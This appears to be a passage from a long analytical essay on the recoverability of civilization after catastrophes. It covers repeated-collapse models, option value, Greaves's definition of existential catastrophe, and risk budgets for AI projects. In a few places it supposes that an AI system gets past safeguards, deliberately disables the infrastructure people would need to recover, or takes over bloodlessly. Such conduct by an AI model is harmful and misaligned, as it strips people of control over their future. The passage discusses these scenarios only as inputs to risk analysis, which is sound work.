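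(1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

The essay dates the start of the dangerous period to 1945, when people first had nuclear weapons. In its most optimistic case, the period lasts 120 years with a risk of 0.1 percent per year, which leaves about 40 years and a 96 percent chance of getting through them. A rebuilt civilization would have to go through all 120 years again, so its chance would fall to 89 percent even if it progressed just as fast, to 62 percent if progress took four times as long, and to 15 percent if it took 16 times as long.

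Leftover metal and machines, and greater caution about dangerous technology, might instead make a second attempt easier. Arepo answers that the leftovers would mainly help the first civilization that rebuilds, and that much of the metal would corrode into thinly scattered particles within about 500 years. The repeated-collapse model can include greater caution by giving later periods a 0.5 chance of security, 0.4 of collapse and 0.1 of extinction. A collapse then reduces humanity's prospects by 6 percent.

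In *two tools for rethinking existential risk*, Arepo presents two calculators that let people enter their own probabilities into more detailed versions of such a model. Arepo's own early estimate, given with a warning not to take it too seriously, is that humanity has a 52 percent chance of eventually settling other stars, and a 23 percent chance if it falls back to pre-industrial technology.

| Assumptions | Chance of success now | Chance after a collapse | Share of prospects lost |
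|---|---|---|---|
| Later periods are safer | 75% | 70% | 6% |
| Later periods are the same | 73% | 65% | 10% |
| Later periods are riskier | 65% | 49% | 24% |
| Progress takes 4 times as long (*Fruit picking as an existential risk*) | 96% | 62% | 36% |
| Arepo's early estimate (*two tools for rethinking existential risk*) | 52% | 23% | 56% |
| Progress takes 16 times as long (*Fruit picking as an existential risk*) | 96% | 15% | 84% |

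The two rows from *Fruit picking as an existential risk* assume that survivors rebuild and leave out any third or later attempt, while the other rows include the chance of never rebuilding. The rows are therefore not strictly comparable, but they show that people who agree survivors would probably regain industry can disagree enormously about how bad a collapse would be.

None of these models measures how well people live. The repeated-collapse model would count a worldwide dictatorship that abolished every dangerous technology as lasting security, although it might be the permanent loss of influence that Sienicki and Sienicki include in their formula.

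Arepo also accepts that the argument would be irrelevant if artificial general intelligence arrived within about a decade and then either killed everyone or solved all of humanity's other problems. The argument would still apply to AI disasters that people survived, such as one that shut down communications or set off a nuclear war.

### Q is a guess

The losses in the table range from 6 to 84 percent, and no experiment could narrow the range much. Researchers can measure how quickly a hospital restores its records after a cyberattack, or how often engineers notice a dangerous fault in time to stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki think such studies can inform parts of an estimate, but they do not think the studies reveal Q for a worldwide disaster. A town that gets its electricity back a week after a storm has usually relied on repair crews and parts from towns the storm missed, and after a global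 collapse there might be no such towns. 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* cautions that its conclusions could be mistaken because researchers have done very little work on the subject.

Arepo admits that the numbers people enter into the calculators are guesses, but argues that the alternative is to guess without saying so. A charity that spends its whole budget on preventing extinction is already assuming that smaller catastrophes do too little lasting damage, or are too hard to prevent, to deserve the money. Suppose a nuclear war would cut humanity's chance of reaching the stars by 51 percent, and that a donor is twice as likely to prevent one as to prevent extinction by AI. Trying to prevent the war would then do slightly more good on average, since 2 × 0.51 is just over 1.

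This argument supports writing the numbers down, but it gives little reason to trust the result. If the war cut the chance by 49 percent, the donor's best choice would be the other option, and nobody can estimate the figure that precisely. The calculation is more useful for identifying which assumptions matter. The outcome in the table depends heavily on how long a rebuilt civilization would stay in danger, which has been studied much less than whether survivors could restart industry.

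### Credit for preparation

If recoverability depends on what survivors have left, people can improve it before a catastrophe. They can build refuges, develop foods that do not need sunlight, and keep spare equipment that runs without AI. They can also conserve resources for survivors, for instance by recovering phosphorus from sewage. On the event view, such work improves recoverability only if it changes the event itself, for example by reducing the number of deaths.

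*Civilisation Resilience*, a separate paper from the similarly titled 80,000 Hours page, describes three layers of defence: preventing a disaster, containing it once it starts, and making sure that civilization survives it. The total risk is the product of the chances that each layer fails, so halving any one of those chances halves the total. Better preparation for recovery can therefore reduce the risk as much as better prevention.

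In the formula, this holds only for permanent losses that follow a catastrophe. Raising Q from 80 to 90 percent halves 1 − Q, but total existential risk in the earlier example falls only from 5 to 4 percent, because 3 percentage points come from losses without a catastrophe. Reducing the risk of those losses takes different preparation. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend keeping people who can do the work without AI, alternatives that are ready to use, and real opportunities to challenge and revise what AI systems have been put in charge of.

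AI companies could also use credit for preparation to excuse recklessness. Suppose a company pays for enough refuges and seed banks to raise Q, the chance that survivors recover, from 80 to 90 percent, then releases a system that doubles the chance of a catastrophe from 10 to 20 percent. The existential risk stays at 2 percent, but if the catastrophe would kill four billion people, expected deaths rise from 400 million to 800 million.

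This objection seems to rule out using the capacity view as the only standard for what a company may do. People who die in a recoverable catastrophe have a complaint regardless of whether civilization recovers, so a rule meant to protect them must also consider severity. The objection does not show that preparation is pointless or that Q is the wrong measure of permanence.

### When AI destroys the capacity to recover

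Preparations help only if they survive the disaster. A refuge with its own water, power and communications could lose all three at once if the same AI model controls them and fails. Prevention and recovery often rely on the same institutions, so an AI system that gets past the safeguards may already have disabled much of what people would need to recover. A hostile system might do so deliberately.

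The formula can handle this because Q is the chance of avoiding permanent loss given the catastrophe that actually happens. But a Q estimated from pandemics and earthquakes should not be applied to an AI that fights back, so it is safer to estimate Q separately for each kind of catastrophe. Suppose the 10 percent chance of a catastrophe consists of an 8 percent chance of a pandemic, with a Q of 95 percent, and a 2 percent chance of a violent AI takeover, with a Q of 20 percent. The average Q is still 80 percent, but the pandemic contributes only 0.4 percentage points of existential risk and the takeover contributes 1.6. Even perfect pandemic preparation could remove only a fifth of this combined risk.

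Average Q can also fall when existential risk falls. If better vaccines and laboratory security cut the chance of the pandemic from 8 to 2 percent, the total existential risk from the two catastrophes falls from 2 to 1.7 percent. But average Q drops from 80 to 57.5 percent, because takeovers make up a larger share of the remaining catastrophes. A government that judged its progress by Q alone would wrongly conclude that these measures had made the world less able to recover.

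## Recoverability as the value of the options that remain

A civilization can regain everything on a list of lost goods and still have a much worse future than it would have had. Suppose the survivors of a collapse have a 90 percent chance of rebuilding industry, but under a dictatorship that makes the future worth half what it would have been without the collapse. Someone who asked only about industry would put the chance of recovery at 90 percent. On the option-value view, irreversibility is the value lost when good futures become unreachable or much less likely. If a future without industry is worth nothing, humanity loses 55 percent of the expected value of its future, because 0.9 × 0.5 leaves 45 percent.

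### What waiting is worth

The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how to choose between preserving a redwood forest and clear-cutting it when nobody yet knows what the forest will be worth. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public woodland. The usual method was to replace each uncertain benefit with its average and approve a project if the total was positive. Their work showed that planners who use this method approve irreversible projects too often, even if they do not mind risk, because it ignores what they might learn by waiting.

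The same reasoning applies to a parliament considering an AI-enforced constitution that nobody could ever repeal. Suppose the constitution has a 60 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 percent chance of doing 10 units of harm. Adopting it today is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 units on average, so parliament would adopt it under the usual method. But if parliament loses 1 unit by waiting a year and learns in that time whether the constitution would do good or harm, it can reject a harmful one. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 1, or 5 units on average.

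If parliament learns nothing during the year, it faces the same gamble at the end. It would then adopt the constitution, gaining 2 units on average, but would have lost 1 unit by waiting. Waiting would therefore be worth 1 unit, compared with 2 for adopting the constitution today.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes two measures that economists had often confused. The value of learning, for a parliament that will wait anyway, is 5 − 1, or 4 units. The net gain from waiting rather than adopting the constitution today is 5 − 2, or 3 units. The net gain is the better measure of the loss from irreversibility here. Forcing parliament to adopt the constitution today would destroy 3 units of expected value, even if the constitution later turned out well.

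According to OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, waiting has this extra value only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that postponing a decision has value only if one learns something in the meantime, and that learning has value only if one can still choose afterwards.

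Real evidence is rarely conclusive. If the year produces a verdict on the constitution that is right 80 percent of the time, waiting is worth 3 units. At 70 percent it is worth 2, the same as adopting the constitution today. At 60 percent the verdict is useless, because parliament would do just as well by ignoring it. So an argument for delay needs some reason to expect good evidence, and the decision's irreversibility does not provide one.

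People seem to follow this logic to some extent. In a laboratory experiment, Rauchs and Willinger found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information will commit themselves less today (*Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, 1996). However, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that, in theory, the prediction can fail for someone who is very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

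Few decisions are as final as parliament's. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats reversibility as a matter of degree. It depends on how far the effects of an action would fade if people stopped sustaining them, and on how far people could undo them if they tried. Suppose parliament could adopt a constitution with a repeal clause that has a probability *q* of working. If the constitution is bad, it does 1 unit of harm before a successful repeal, or the full 10 units if the repeal fails. Adopting it today is then worth

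0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × (*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 10) = 2 + 3.6*q*.

A clause that was certain to work would raise the value of adopting the constitution today from 2 to 5.6 units, making adoption today better than waiting. But if the clause has less than about an 83 percent chance of working, waiting is better.

### Lost options and irreplaceable losses

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought this reasoning into debates about regulation. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) recommends that regulators who do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later, for instance by paying for precautions now. But people who call the extinction of tigers irreversible usually also mean that nothing could take the tigers' place.

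*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) distinguishes trivially irreversible losses from the ones people worry about. Every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time moves in one direction. A person who plays tennis this afternoon will never get the afternoon back. Losing a wisdom tooth is also permanent, but it does not call for special precautions. The losses that people worry about either close off choices they might later want to make or destroy something so distinctive that no amount of money or other goods would replace it.

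An irreversible loss can be grave even when delaying the decision has no option value. Suppose a dam would flood the only valley where a certain orchid grows, and botanists already know everything about the orchid that could affect the decision. Delay would have no option value, because there is nothing left to learn. Losing the orchid could still be grave, because other flowers would not make up for it.

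Something can be irreplaceable and still have finite value. Sunstein points out that people will pay only so much to protect an endangered species, and that they make only limited sacrifices even for their friends. So someone still has to decide how much the orchid matters compared with the electricity from the dam.

For people who care about humans in particular, human extinction would be an irreplaceable loss even if an equally good AI civilization followed and the total value of the possible futures hardly fell. The option-value view can include this loss only by giving humans a value of their own. People who agree that humans are irreplaceable may still disagree about how large that value is.

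### Three readings of "potential"

Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe by the destruction of humanity's potential, which sounds like a loss of options. Greaves examines three possible meanings of "potential".

The simplest definition of potential is the value of the best future that is still possible. Potential in this sense can fall but never rise, because nothing can make an impossible future possible again. If someone stays home on the night she would have met the love of her life at a party, that future may be gone for good. An existential catastrophe would be an event that greatly lowered the value of the best future still possible.

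One problem is that hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. The woman who missed the party might meet the same person on a train. It is even physically possible, though extremely unlikely, that a random fluctuation would restore an extinct humanity atom by atom.

Greaves's case "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch" raises a more realistic problem. A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its technology and structure make it very likely to last until humans die out, but people have about a 1 percent chance of overthrowing it. The best possible future is still as good as it was before the takeover, so on this reading humanity has lost no potential.

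This badly misdescribes the case, as an example with invented numbers shows. On a scale where immediate extinction is worth 0 and the best possible future is worth 100, suppose humanity's future was worth 60 on average before the takeover. Afterward, it is worth 2 if the regime lasts and 60 if people overthrow it. With a 1 percent chance of overthrow, the average is now 0.01 × 60 + 0.99 × 2, or about 2.6. Humanity has lost 96 percent of the expected value of its future, although the best possible future is still worth 100.

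Potential could instead mean how well things would go, on average, if humanity acted as well as it could. Ord considers this reading, which has some appeal because people often say that a talented student who never works has great potential. Greaves rejects it because many existential catastrophes are catastrophes because people will not act well. The nine immortal rulers who could give up power at any weekly meeting illustrate her point. If they count as part of humanity, the best humanity could do is for five of them to vote for freedom next week. On this reading, humanity's potential would be almost intact even if the nine ruled for a million years.

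Greaves accepts the reading of "potential" as expected value, the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. This reading gives the right answer for the escape hatch, because making a good future very unlikely lowers expected value nearly as much as making it impossible. She concludes that it would be clearer to define existential catastrophe by expected value and leave out the word "potential".

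How to judge the lock-in that fixes a future worth 20 out of 100 also depends on what "potential" means. If it means the best possible future, humanity loses most of its potential. If it means the expected value of the future, the lock-in increases it, given MacAskill's low estimate of the average future. But that average has to include the chance that people would learn more and choose better if they kept their options open. Leaving this out would repeat the mistake of the planners who ignored what they could learn about the forest.

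### Defining existential catastrophe by expected value

Greaves calls an event an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys much of the expected value of humanity's future. To decide how much is enough, she measures the loss as a fraction of what immediate, painless extinction would cost. Leaving aside permanence, an event C qualifies if

E[V, p] − E[V, p<sub>C</sub>] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p<sub>X</sub>]).

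V is the value of a possible future, and E[V, p] is its average under p, the probabilities that the available evidence supports. These probabilities become p<sub>C</sub> supposing that C happens, and p<sub>X</sub> supposing that humanity goes extinct immediately. The left side is therefore the loss from C, and the bracket on the right is the loss from extinction. The fraction α is somewhat arbitrary, and Greaves thinks either 90 or 50 percent would be reasonable.

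With the numbers above, the dictatorship causes a loss of 57.4 units, and extinction would cause a loss of 60. The dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe even with α at 90 percent, which requires a loss of more than 54 units. If people had a 7 percent chance of overthrowing the regime, it would no longer meet the 90 percent standard, but it would still meet the 50 percent standard unless that chance were above about 48 percent.

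If they did overthrow the regime, Greaves could call the takeover an existential catastrophe and the revolution an "existential eucatastrophe", Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt's term for an event that increases expected value by a comparably huge amount. The regime's fall would then not mean that its rise was never an existential catastrophe.

The phrase "on the supposition that C happens" needs careful reading, because an event can be evidence of a disaster without causing it. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but breaking the barometer does not prevent the storm. Similarly, in the secret lock-in, where only the dictators' inner circle knows that the regime is permanent, a published proof of its permanence would be evidence of the disaster but not its cause.

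Suppose the public's evidence supports a 20 percent chance that the regime is permanent and the future is worth 2, and an 80 percent chance that it is not permanent and the future is worth 40. The average is 32.4. If someone then publishes a proof that the regime is permanent, the standard update raises the probability of permanence to, say, 99 percent, which lowers the average to 2.4. By that method, publishing the proof would itself count as an existential catastrophe.

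Greaves instead uses counterfactual imaging, a way to work out what would happen if the event occurred by changing only what the event would cause. Publishing a proof would not make the regime more permanent, so the chance of permanence stays at 20 percent and the average stays at 32.4. In the other 80 percent of cases, the proof would be misleading. She chooses this method because it treats the takeover as the catastrophe and the proof as evidence about it.

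Checking instead whether people's estimates fall after an event would miss the worst cases, because extinction leaves nobody to make estimates and people might stay hopeful forever under a secret lock-in. Greaves's method also has to start from the evidence available before the event. Someone who had known all along about a dictatorship that began in 2010 would already have accounted for it in an estimate made in 2023, so it would cause no further drop.

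Greaves's definition still depends on how one describes the event. If the future was worth 60 before the takeover, then on the public's evidence it is worth 32.4 given that "a dictatorship takes over", a loss of 46 percent. Given that "a permanent dictatorship takes over", it is worth 2, a loss of 97 percent. With α at 50 percent, the event counts as an existential catastrophe only under the second description. Using objective chances instead of evidence would avoid this, since the regime's real chance of falling does not depend on what anyone knows. But physics, psychology and political science might each give different chances, so someone would have to decide which science to use. Greaves leans towards evidence for this reason, and says that others could reasonably disagree.

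### Who will choose later

Keeping options open is worth little if the wrong people will choose among them. This is a problem for the common argument that we should prevent extinction because survivors could still decide later what kind of future to create, while extinction would end that choice. *Option value*, an introductory guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions that people have made this argument.

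*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, considers how the argument applies to settling space. If later generations knew more about ethics and the universe, leaving the decision to them would have option value. But the paper argues that this value is small, because most of the expected harm lies in futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than people could make today.

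In the parliament example, waiting was worth 5 units on the assumption that a well-meaning parliament would make the later decision. An indifferent successor, who would adopt the constitution whatever the evidence showed, would reduce the value of waiting to 1. A malicious successor, who would adopt it only if it was harmful, would reduce the value to −5. Waiting is better than adopting the constitution today if the chance of a well-meaning successor is more than 25 percent when the alternative is an indifferent one, or more than 70 percent when the alternative is a malicious one.

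These thresholds assume that the successor's character is independent of whether the constitution is harmful. The two might be correlated, since the corrupt officials who would misuse the constitution might also decide whether to adopt it. Suppose the successor has a 70 percent chance of being well-meaning and a 30 percent chance of being indifferent. If these chances are the same whether the constitution is good or bad, waiting is worth 3.8 units. If the successor is instead always well-meaning when the constitution is good, but only a quarter of the time when it is bad, the overall chance is still 70 percent. Waiting is then worth only 2 units, no more than adopting the constitution today, because the successor usually fails to refuse a bad constitution.

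This is the most serious objection to valuing open options for their own sake, but it does not imply that humanity's future is bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that preventing extinction is good on most of the moral views they consider, partly because powerful future agents are much more likely to share people's present values, or to care about morally neutral things, than to want what people now find terrible.

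The people who choose later also need the power to act. After an AI takeover, nearly every future that was physically possible before might still be possible, but the AI would be the one choosing among them. People in the handover case, who are rich and healthy but powerless, could imagine a better future but would have no way to bring it about. Expected value accounts for this, because the probability of each future depends on who has power and what they want. But if the AI happened to choose well, expected value might not fall unless self-government had some value of its own.

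### Weighing the options

Counting the futures that remain possible without considering how good they are would give absurd results. A catastrophe that left only a thousand slightly different tyrannies possible would count as more recoverable than one that left only three kinds of democracy. A permanent ban on slavery reduces the number of possible societies, but few people would call that a loss. A measure of recoverability therefore has to weight the options by their value, and people disagree about the weights.

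A treaty that permanently confined humanity to Earth would show how large the disagreement is. Suppose that before the treaty, people had an even chance of settling other planets. The table gives invented values for three observers, with an empty universe set at 0.

| Observer's view | Value if people settle space | Value if they stay on Earth | Expected value before the treaty | Effect of the treaty |
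|---|---|---|---|---|
| More happy lives make the future better | 100 | 1 | 50.5 | Loses 98% |
| One flourishing planet is nearly enough | 100 | 90 | 95 | Loses 5% |
| Preventing suffering matters most | −100 | −1 | −50.5 | Prevents most of the harm |

The first observer would call the treaty an existential catastrophe, the second a minor loss and the third a great success. More research on the treaty would not settle their dispute, because all three already agree about what it does and how likely each future was.

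Greaves's formula fails for the third observer, who thinks extinction would be an improvement. For that observer, the loss from extinction is negative, so even an event that changed nothing would pass the test. Greaves acknowledges that her benchmark picks out terrible events only if premature extinction is enormously bad, and that people who reject this would need another benchmark. She adds that even they may regard a worldwide totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe.

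Ord and Cotton-Barratt suggested to Greaves that defining existential catastrophe without value judgements might make scientists who avoid discussing values more comfortable studying existential risk. Greaves doubts that this would resolve much, because people who agreed on which events were existential catastrophes would still disagree about how bad those events were.

Disagreement about values may also matter more than the value of waiting. The OECD guide describes a study of Costa Rica's tropical forests, which found that uncertainty about their worth justified preserving more of them. But this uncertainty mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefit people in other countries. According to the guide, there are too few studies to know whether this is generally true.

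### When delay and prohibition close options

Waiting can itself be irreversible. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* warns that delay often gradually reduces the benefits of an action and sometimes removes the only chance to take it. If parliament has a 50 percent chance of losing the opportunity to adopt its constitution during the year, waiting is worth 0.5 × 6 − 1, or 2 units, the same as adopting it today. If a hostile power might instead use the year to impose something that does 10 units of harm, a 19 percent chance of this is enough to make waiting worse than adopting the constitution today.

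Both sides of a decision often involve irreversible losses. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But a country cannot get back the money it spends on new power stations, so it also has a reason to wait until it knows more. Sunstein mentions that replacing fossil fuels may also mean more nuclear power, which carries irreversible dangers of its own. He thinks the losses from climate change justify the spending, but he bases this on a comparison of the size and likelihood of the losses, since irreversibility alone could support either side.

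The same is true of a pause in AI development. A pause might give researchers time to learn whether a system is safe, but in the meantime people would die of diseases that AI might have cured. A permanent ban would give up the benefits of AI even if researchers later found a safe way to build it. And if only a strong world government could enforce the ban, that government might also gain the power to make many other choices permanent.

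Even a temporary measure may be hard to end. Sunstein discusses an opinion in which the American judge Stephen Breyer observed that officials are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than to abandon one they have barely started. An environmental study finished after work has begun may therefore change nothing, although the law still allows officials to stop. Similarly, an agency created to enforce a ten-year ban on some kind of AI might find reasons to extend the ban, and an AI system that a ministry adopted for a one-year trial might be running the ministry by the time the trial ends.

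Closing an option is sometimes the right choice. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would steer towards the Sirens if he could. Sunstein calls the benefit of such a commitment "precommitment value" and gives constitutions as another example. A parliament that expected a malicious successor would do better to rule out its constitution permanently, for a value of 0, than to leave the successor a choice worth −5. But if the parliament was wrong about its successor, it would lose the 5 units that a well-meaning one could have gained.

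## What each view counts against a risk budget

A regulator who uses a risk budget to approve or refuse an AI project needs to decide how much each catastrophe the project might cause counts against the budget. That amount often depends on which view of recoverability the regulator takes, so the same project can be within the budget on one view and over it on another.

### Why permanent losses need a cumulative cap

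Suppose that each year there is a 0.1 percent chance of an AI takeover that nobody could ever reverse, and a 1 percent chance of a pandemic from which civilization would recover 99 times out of 100. The pandemic is ten times as likely in any single year, but the yearly chance of one that does permanent damage is only 1 percent of 1 percent, or 0.01 percent. Over a century, the chance of permanent loss is 9.5 percent from a takeover (1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>) and about 1 percent from a pandemic. If the budget counts only permanent losses, the takeover uses more than nine times as much of it.

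A limit on each year's risk would not be enough. A company that took a 0.9 percent risk of extinction every year would never break a 1 percent limit, but the chance of extinction within a century would be about 60 percent. The regulator therefore has to subtract each year's risk from a fixed total, even if the year passes safely.

To stay within 1 percent, the yearly risk has to average about 1 in 10,000 over a century, or about 1 in 100,000 over a thousand years. Ord does not ask for zero risk even for a budget that covers humanity's entire future. *What is existential security?* quotes him calling zero risk impossible and warning that aiming for it might backfire.

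*Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* lists focusing on cumulative risk as one of the errors that have led many authors to overestimate the value of reducing existential risk, often by orders of magnitude. One of its examples is Bostrom's scenario in which humanity lasts a billion years. That is ten million centuries, and people alive now can directly reduce the risk in only one or two of them. If every later century carried a 1 percent risk, removing this century's risk entirely would still leave humanity with almost no chance of lasting a billion years.

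This is a good reason to doubt some very large estimates of what a single safety measure achieves. It is a weaker objection to a cap, because a regulator can choose a period that present decisions affect, such as the next century or the life of a project.

### Five events and a 1 percent budget

The table below applies the three views to an invented project with a risk budget of 1 percent. The project could cause at most one of five events, and there is an 85.3 percent chance that it causes none.

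On the event view, the regulator counts the full probability of any event that kills most people, which here includes the collapse. On the capacity view, it counts the probability that people die out or permanently lose civilization or their influence over it. On the option-value view, it counts the average share of the future's value that humanity loses. Humanity loses all of that value if it goes extinct or fails to recover from the collapse or from the disaster that kills 100 million people. Reversing a takeover restores all of it.

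| Event | Probability | Aftermath | Event view | Capacity view | Option-value view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 0.2% | No recovery | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Collapse | 1% | 90% chance of recovery, to a future worth 10% less | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.19% |
| Bloodless AI takeover | 0.5% | 2% chance of reversal, otherwise 90% of value lost | 0 | 0.49% | 0.441% |
| Lock-in | 10% | 5% of value lost | 0 | 0 | 0.5% |
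| Disaster that kills 100 million | 3% | 99.9% chance of recovery | 0 | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| **Total** | | | **1.2%** | **0.793%** | **1.334%** |

On the event view, the collapse counts against the budget at its full probability, 1 percent. On the capacity view, only the 10 percent of cases without recovery count, so the total is 0.1 percent. On the option-value view, the other 90 percent of cases also count in part, because the rebuilt future is worth 10 percent less. The total is then 1% × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 0.19 percent.

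On the event view, neither the takeover nor the lock-in counts against the risk budget, because nobody dies in them. The disaster doesn't count either, because its 100 million deaths are little more than 1 percent of humanity.

The lock-in also counts as zero against the risk budget on the capacity view, because people still have a working civilization and can influence most of what it does. The regulator could add whatever the lock-in fixed, such as the form of government, to the list of things people must be able to regain. But the capacity view depends only on whether people regain what is on the list, so the lock-in would then count as the full 10 percent. Zero seems too low for a permanent loss of 5 percent of the future's value, and 10 percent seems far too high.

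The event that counts most against the risk budget differs by view. On the event view, it is the collapse, which accounts for five sixths of the total. On the capacity view, it is the takeover, because survivors of a collapse usually rebuild while people almost never reverse a takeover. On the option-value view, it is the lock-in, which does far less damage than the takeover but is 20 times as likely.

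The project is over budget on both the event view and the option-value view, but the remedies have little in common. On the event view, the company could meet the limit by cutting the chance of collapse from 1 to 0.8 percent. On the option-value view, that would lower the total by only 0.038 percentage points, and even preventing every collapse would leave the total over the limit, at 1.144 percent. Cutting the chance of the lock-in from 10 to 3.3 percent would meet the limit on this view, but it would not lower the total on either of the other views.

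### Expected loss is not a probability

The option-value total of 1.334 percent is an expected loss, the average share of the future's value that the project would destroy. It is not the chance that something terrible happens. A 10 percent chance of losing 5 percent of that value counts the same as a 0.5 percent chance of losing all of it.

With the table's inputs, the chance of some permanent loss is 11.7 percent, because every lock-in and every collapse causes one. The loss in those cases averages about 11.4 percent of the future's value, and multiplying the two percentages gives the total expected loss of 1.334 percent.

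Comparing all three totals with the same 1 percent therefore mixes two kinds of limit, because the budget is a maximum probability for the event and capacity views and a maximum expected loss for the option-value view. Someone who accepts a 1 percent chance of losing everything might reasonably either refuse a certain loss of 1 percent or prefer it. A regulator who adopted the option-value view would have to decide how large an expected loss to accept, rather than copy a limit written for probabilities.

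We can go back to a probability by counting only events whose expected loss passes a threshold, as Greaves does in her definition of existential catastrophe. If the threshold were 50 percent of the loss from extinction, both extinction and the takeover would count, for a total of 0.7 percent. If it were 90 percent, the takeover would fall short by less than two percentage points, because its average loss is 88.2 percent after allowing for the chance of reversal. Only extinction would then count, and the total would fall to 0.2 percent.

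### How much the guesses matter

If the chance of recovering from the collapse were 50 percent instead of 90, the total on the capacity view would rise from 0.793 to 1.193 percent, which is over budget. The project passes only if the chance of recovery is above about 69 percent. No expert could say with confidence whether it is, because so little is known about rebuilding after a worldwide collapse.

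The event view avoids this problem only by ignoring recovery, so its total stays at 1.2 percent whatever the survivors' chances are.

On the option-value view, the least certain input is the 5 percent loss from the lock-in. If the lock-in removed only 1.6 percent of the future's value, the project would be within the budget. Some evidence about soil, coal and libraries can inform an estimate of the chance of rebuilding, but it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that a set of laws made the next million years 5 percent worse rather than 1 percent.

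### Exchanging extinction risk for a worse future

Small permanent losses can matter more than a risk of extinction. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi give an example called "Strong World Government". In this example, advanced biological weapons would let small terrorist groups kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 percent to zero. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would make civilization 5 percent less valuable at every future time.

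They split the effect of an action *x* into two parts. *P<sub>b</sub>* and *P<sub>x</sub>* are the chances of avoiding existential catastrophe without and with the action, and *K<sub>b</sub>* and *K<sub>x</sub>* are the average values of the future if people do avoid one. The change in expected value is

(*P<sub>x</sub>* − *P<sub>b</sub>*) × *K<sub>b</sub>* + *P<sub>x</sub>* × (*K<sub>x</sub>* − *K<sub>b</sub>*).

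The part before the plus sign is the existential impact, the gain or loss from changing the chance of catastrophe. The rest is the trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe.

If a future in which humanity survives without the world government is worth 100, forming the government has an existential impact of 0.01 × 100, a gain of 1, and a trajectory impact of 1 × (95 − 100), a loss of 5. This lowers the expected value of the future by 4, from 99 to 95. Forming the government would be worthwhile only if the original risk of extinction were above 5 percent, or if the permanent loss were below 1 percent.

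The terrorists alone would use up a 1 percent risk budget on all three views. Forming the government would reduce the risk counted against the budget to zero on the event and capacity views, since nobody would die and humans would still run civilization. On the option-value view, it would raise that risk to 5 percent. Someone following Bostrom's maxipok principle would also choose the government, because it reduces existential risk.

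The example shows that reducing existential risk can make the future worse on average. It isn't evidence that any actual world government would lower the future's value by 5 percent, and one that people could later reform might lower it by much less.

### Are futures either very good or nearly worthless?

Defenders of maxipok can reply that futures worth 95 out of 100 are very unlikely. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if the likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. MacAskill and Assadi call the strong form of this idea Dichotomy. It holds that nearly all the probability lies close to zero value or close to some very high value, and that nothing people do can move the future out of those two groups.

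If this is true, the only way a world government can lower the future's expected value by 5 percent is by adding a 5 percent chance that the future is nearly worthless. That would be an existential risk, so a follower of maxipok would reject the government too.

Dichotomy would also remove most of the difference between the capacity view and the option-value view. In the table, the rebuilt civilization and the lock-in would both belong to the very good group, and small differences within that group would hardly matter. The future after a permanent takeover would belong to the nearly worthless group. If each future is rounded to the value of its group, the option-value charges equal the capacity charges, which total 0.793 percent. Whether the project is within the budget therefore depends on whether Dichotomy is true.

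One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilization will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. Even fairly selfish people might bring this about once they were rich enough, because spending more on most selfish wants brings less and less satisfaction. Suppose someone's satisfaction is ln(*x*) + 0.001*y*, where *x* is what she spends on herself and *y* is what she spends on doing good. She spends the first 1,000 units on herself. After that, each unit adds more satisfaction if she spends it on doing good, so if she had a million units, she would spend 99.9 percent of them that way.

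MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires have no limit. A person might want to live for as long as possible, or to collect star systems. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. People might also spend their fortunes on mistaken ideas of the good, such as building endless temples to their god. The argument they are answering shows why rich people might become generous, but not that they would be generous in the right way.

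Another argument is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be, so that many different futures come close to it. A hundred billion free and happy people, at peace on an unspoiled Earth, already seems close to that limit. MacAskill and Assadi's intuition is that no future could be good enough to justify giving this one up for a 0.1 percent chance of reaching it and a 99.9 percent risk of extinction.

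But badness doesn't seem to have a similar limit. Ten times as many people in constant agony seems about ten times as bad. Bad futures could then range from slightly to vastly worse than nothing, with no reason to cluster around one value. Even a tiny chance of the worst ones would outweigh the limited good humanity could achieve. It might then be better on average if humanity died out, so this reasoning would hardly support maxipok.

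A third argument is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than almost any other likely use, so nearly every future that missed it would be close to worthless by comparison. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

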